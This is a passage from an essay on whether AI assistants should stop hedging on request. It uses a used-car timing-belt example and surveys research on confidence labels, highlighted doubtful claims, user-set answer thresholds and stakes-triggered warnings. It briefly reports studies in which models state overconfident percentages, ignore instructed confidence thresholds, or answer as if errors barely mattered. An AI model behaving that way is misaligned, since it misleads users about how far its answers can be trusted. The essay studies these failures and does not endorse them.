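p ÷ (1 − p) > extra cost of a confident error ÷ extra value of a confident right answer

With the original scores, the right-hand side is 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10, which means odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. In the quiz, it is 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1, or even odds. The owner's break-even point for checking the service schedule, given earlier, was 97.5%, or 39 to 1. A confident error would have to score −8.8 to match that, so the original scores understate what is at stake for the owner.

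The formula also shows that part of the decision is a matter of taste, since only the user can judge how much nicer a right answer is to read when it is worded confidently. But how much worse confident wording makes an error depends largely on facts the user can be wrong about, such as those about belts, valves and repair bills.

These results favour making hedging depend on the stakes, but they don't refute the view that the standard of honesty is fixed, because the scores measure only what the user gains and loses. Someone who thinks misleading a reader is wrong will still object to a misleading unhedged answer in a quiz, even if unhedged answers score better there on average. The objection fails only if the quiz player understands that the answer is a guess.

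The calculation also assumes that the assistant's confidence is well calibrated. The forecasting model described earlier wrote "93%" on answers that were right 70% of the time. A flat statement would be worth 0.72 if the 93% were accurate, but at 70% it would be worth −0.20, while a hedge would be worth 0.26.

### One confidence line for each answer

The simplest way to keep doubt out of an answer's wording is to show it on a separate line below. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of this in *When Should I Trust This?*, with 5,151 American adults who use AI. Each person saw a screenshot of one answer, about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. Most of the screenshots also showed high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a sentence about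 how far sources agreed.

People rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. That difference is tiny, given that the percentages were 85% and 30%. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator they had seen made no significant difference, although high confidence in a wrong answer reduced trust in the assistant the most. Each person judged a single screenshot, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to use the line over weeks.

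Interviews with eight AI users suggest one reason for the weak effect. Some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the assistant had double-checked. Writing "70% likely to be right" instead of "Confidence: 70%" would at least rule out some of these readings.

Showing a single figure for the model's uncertainty doesn't reliably improve decisions either. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw this uncertainty as a bar agreed with 77% of the model's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% for people who didn't see the bar. These differences could be due to chance, but they are no evidence that the bar helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The model supplied the figure itself, and models are often overconfident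 about their answers.

Results from other high-stakes tasks are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's confidence levels significantly improved people's performance. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, showing low confidence made people trust and agree with the system less and take longer to diagnose. The researchers also report a small drop in performance, which they attribute to people trusting high-confidence recommendations too readily. Poelitz and colleagues describe earlier research in which people accepted more of an AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. A confidence line is more promising for the car's owner, who can settle the question by checking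 the service schedule.

### Marks on doubtful claims

A single confidence figure for a long answer can't show which of its claims are shaky. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of marking individual claims. Eighteen people read long AI-written texts and could make up to five checks on whatever they suspected. In one version, every sentence had a label for low, medium or high support. In the other, the U-Lens system highlighted and ranked a limited number of doubtful points, with a note on how each might be wrong.

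With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on points that contained no error, compared with 1.75 when every sentence was labeled. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged the points they checked more accurately (72.5% against 62.5%), but that difference wasn't significant in such a small study. Some of the benefit probably came from the notes rather than from marking fewer claims.

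The weakness of this design is that readers may trust the text it leaves unmarked. One participant said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring parts of an answer, warns that readers may reasonably infer that unmarked text has passed a check when it hasn't. The danger is greatest with errors that a model repeats every time, because methods based on inconsistency miss them.

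Marking everything avoids that impression, and people seem to like it. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) asked 208 IBM employees to rate several designs. Participants preferred the design that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green to the others, including one that coloured only the phrases below a cut-off. Seeing the marks lowered trust in the model among people who had missed the errors in the plain text and raised it among those who had spotted them. But the passages were short, and the researchers had worked out the marks by comparing the text with a correct version, so no real assistant could mark its own answers as accurately. In the second experiment, adding a number to every word made the text harder to check than leaving it unmarked. Do and colleagues suggest letting users filter out the marks on accurate words, which would make the amount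 of marking adjustable.

Marks can also lower people's trust in a model without changing how they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an answer about academic research to its evidence. Participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly.

Another option is to replace a doubtful claim with a vaguer one that the assistant can state without hedging. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 employees of their company AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. Some participants saw the wrong facts highlighted. Others saw a version with those facts removed or made vaguer, so that "before moving to Paris in 1950" became "before moving to another country in the 1950s". All participants then judged whether a particular statement about the biography's subject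 was correct, and could consult Wikipedia.

| Version | Correct decisions | Trust in the model (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 3.22 |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| Wrong facts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| Wrong facts made vaguer | 90% | 3.87 |

Removing or blurring the wrong facts led to significantly better decisions than highlighting them, though not significantly better than leaving the text unchanged. Human checkers had labelled the facts, so the results show what these designs could achieve with nearly perfect knowledge of the errors. An assistant that relied on its own confidence would blur some true facts and leave some false ones in place.

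Vaguer claims are an especially good way to meet a request for no hedging, because an assistant can state a claim like "another country in the 1950s" with full confidence and without "probably". But this works only when the vaguer claim is still worth making. For the used car, the only vaguer claim is "The engine has a belt or a chain", which the owner already knows.

### Numbers on demand and thresholds set by the user

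An assistant could give the unhedged sentence and show a percentage only if the user taps it. This is the least intrusive of the designs, and it keeps a record of the doubt, but it only helps if people tap. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users about how they check answers, looking for more information online was the most common method and asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common. Those people had to think of asking, so a visible button might get more use, but it would probably still help careful users more than the people most likely to be misled.

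A user could instead choose a threshold in advance, such as "Answer flatly if you're at least 75% sure, and otherwise tell me you don't know." This is the confidence target that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, with the user in charge of it. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same kind of rule:

answer if confidence ≥ κ ÷ (1 + κ)

Here κ is the penalty for a wrong answer when a right one is worth 1. A κ of 3 gives the 75% cut-off from the scoring example. The method considers a range of probabilities for each answer and uses the lowest, which makes it cautious.

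On one set of questions, a Llama model answered 54% when κ was 0.5, and 93% of those answers were right. When κ was 4, it answered only 16%, all correctly. Someone who sets a strict threshold will therefore get no answer to many questions. For the 70% answer about the engine, a threshold of 75% would give the owner "I don't know" and hide that the assistant leans towards a chain.

Models don't always follow a confidence threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers told models to hand a question to a more knowledgeable system if their confidence was below a stated level. The instruction used for GPT-4o barely affected Gemma 3 27B, which handed over fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Gemma responded properly only after the researchers reworded the instruction. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026)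 reports a more basic failure, in which models could often describe their uncertainty accurately but kept answering as if errors barely mattered, even when the penalties were severe.

A safer design would have separate software compare the model's confidence with the threshold, rather than relying on the model to apply the threshold itself. But *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) describes its thresholds as practical settings rather than literal probabilities, and leaves open whether a threshold that works on one subject will work on another. A user who sets 75% after a month of history questions may still get quite different protection when they ask about cars.

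### Who judges the stakes

The remaining design uses flat wording everywhere but keeps a warning for serious risks. The user, the company or the assistant could decide which risks are serious, but none of them is well placed to do so alone.

The owner knows that the service book is missing and that the car has done 95,000 miles. But an owner who doesn't know what a snapped belt does to an engine won't realise that the question is serious, and so won't ask for an exception. The company can set general rules, and OpenAI has already accepted some responsibility by promising ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to safety. A company also wants to avoid blame, though, which gives it a reason to class too many questions as serious.

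The assistant may know what the repair costs but not what the user is about to do. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) shows how the two kinds of knowledge fit together. If someone can act on a claim or hold back, acting is the better choice when the claim's probability is above:

cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of holding back needlessly)

Wrongly skipping the belt job costs the owner $780 more than checking, and a needless check costs $20, so the cut-off is again 97.5%. The researchers also left the costs out of some problems and trained models to recognise that they couldn't decide and to state what was missing.

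An assistant with this skill could ask "Are you deciding whether to skip a belt replacement?" before choosing its wording. The question is worth asking when thousands of dollars may depend on the answer. But asking before every answer would annoy people who want a quick reply even more than hedges do.

Software can also look for risks in the conversation. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes warnings that appear only when a classifier finds a specific problem. The classifier is instructed not to flag a message merely for mentioning a sensitive topic, and to flag medical or legal guidance only if it recommends or sets out a course of action that could affect someone's wellbeing, rights or obligations. It rates a danger as high if the danger could materially threaten wellbeing, safety, privacy or security.

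These rules would not protect the car's owner well. "The engine has a timing chain" is not a recommendation, and a $4,000 repair is mainly a financial loss. A developer could add financial loss to the list, but then questions about phones, boilers and plane tickets might qualify too.

Even a well-timed warning may not help if it only says that the answer could be wrong. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about AI health information, found that messages about risk changed how much people trusted the AI, but not how confident they felt about deciding when to rely on it. Only participants who already had accurate knowledge of AI became more confident about that decision. A warning for the owner should therefore include the next step, checking the service schedule.

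### Would exceptions bring the hedging back?

A setting that turns hedging off would have very little left to switch off if it exempted every topic on which most people say it is important to know when a chatbot isn't confident. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of people said this about health, 77% about legal matters and 72% about financial planning. But 59% also said it about everyday needs such as recipes and travel plans, and 42% about games and entertainment. The respondents were ordinary users, not people who had asked for no hedging.

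The outcome depends mostly on what triggers a warning. Suppose a user asks 100 questions, 20 of which have serious consequences, and the assistant is unsure of a quarter of its answers in each group. With ordinary hedging, the user sees 25 hedges. If the assistant warns only when a question is serious and it is unsure of the answer, the user sees five warnings. If it warns about every serious question, the user sees 20. If a classifier also mistakes one in ten of the other 80 questions for serious ones, the total rises to 28, more than the 25 hedges the user wanted to get rid of. With the same classifier, warning only when the assistant is also unsure cuts the total to seven.

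If users can turn hedging off, an exception for answers that involve both high stakes and real doubt could remove most of the hedging while keeping the hedges that matter most. This works only if the assistant is less confident in its bad answers than in its good ones, because a confidently wrong answer would trigger no warning.

Some users will object even to those five or seven warnings. If the developer lets them turn the warnings off too, the exception is just an adjustable default that takes more effort to change. If the developer refuses, it is treating the warnings as a fixed commitment and needs a better reason than the user's own good, such as risk to other people. An owner who accepts an unhedged answer can choose to risk their own $4,000, but a buyer who reads the same sentence in an advertisement hasn't agreed to take that risk.
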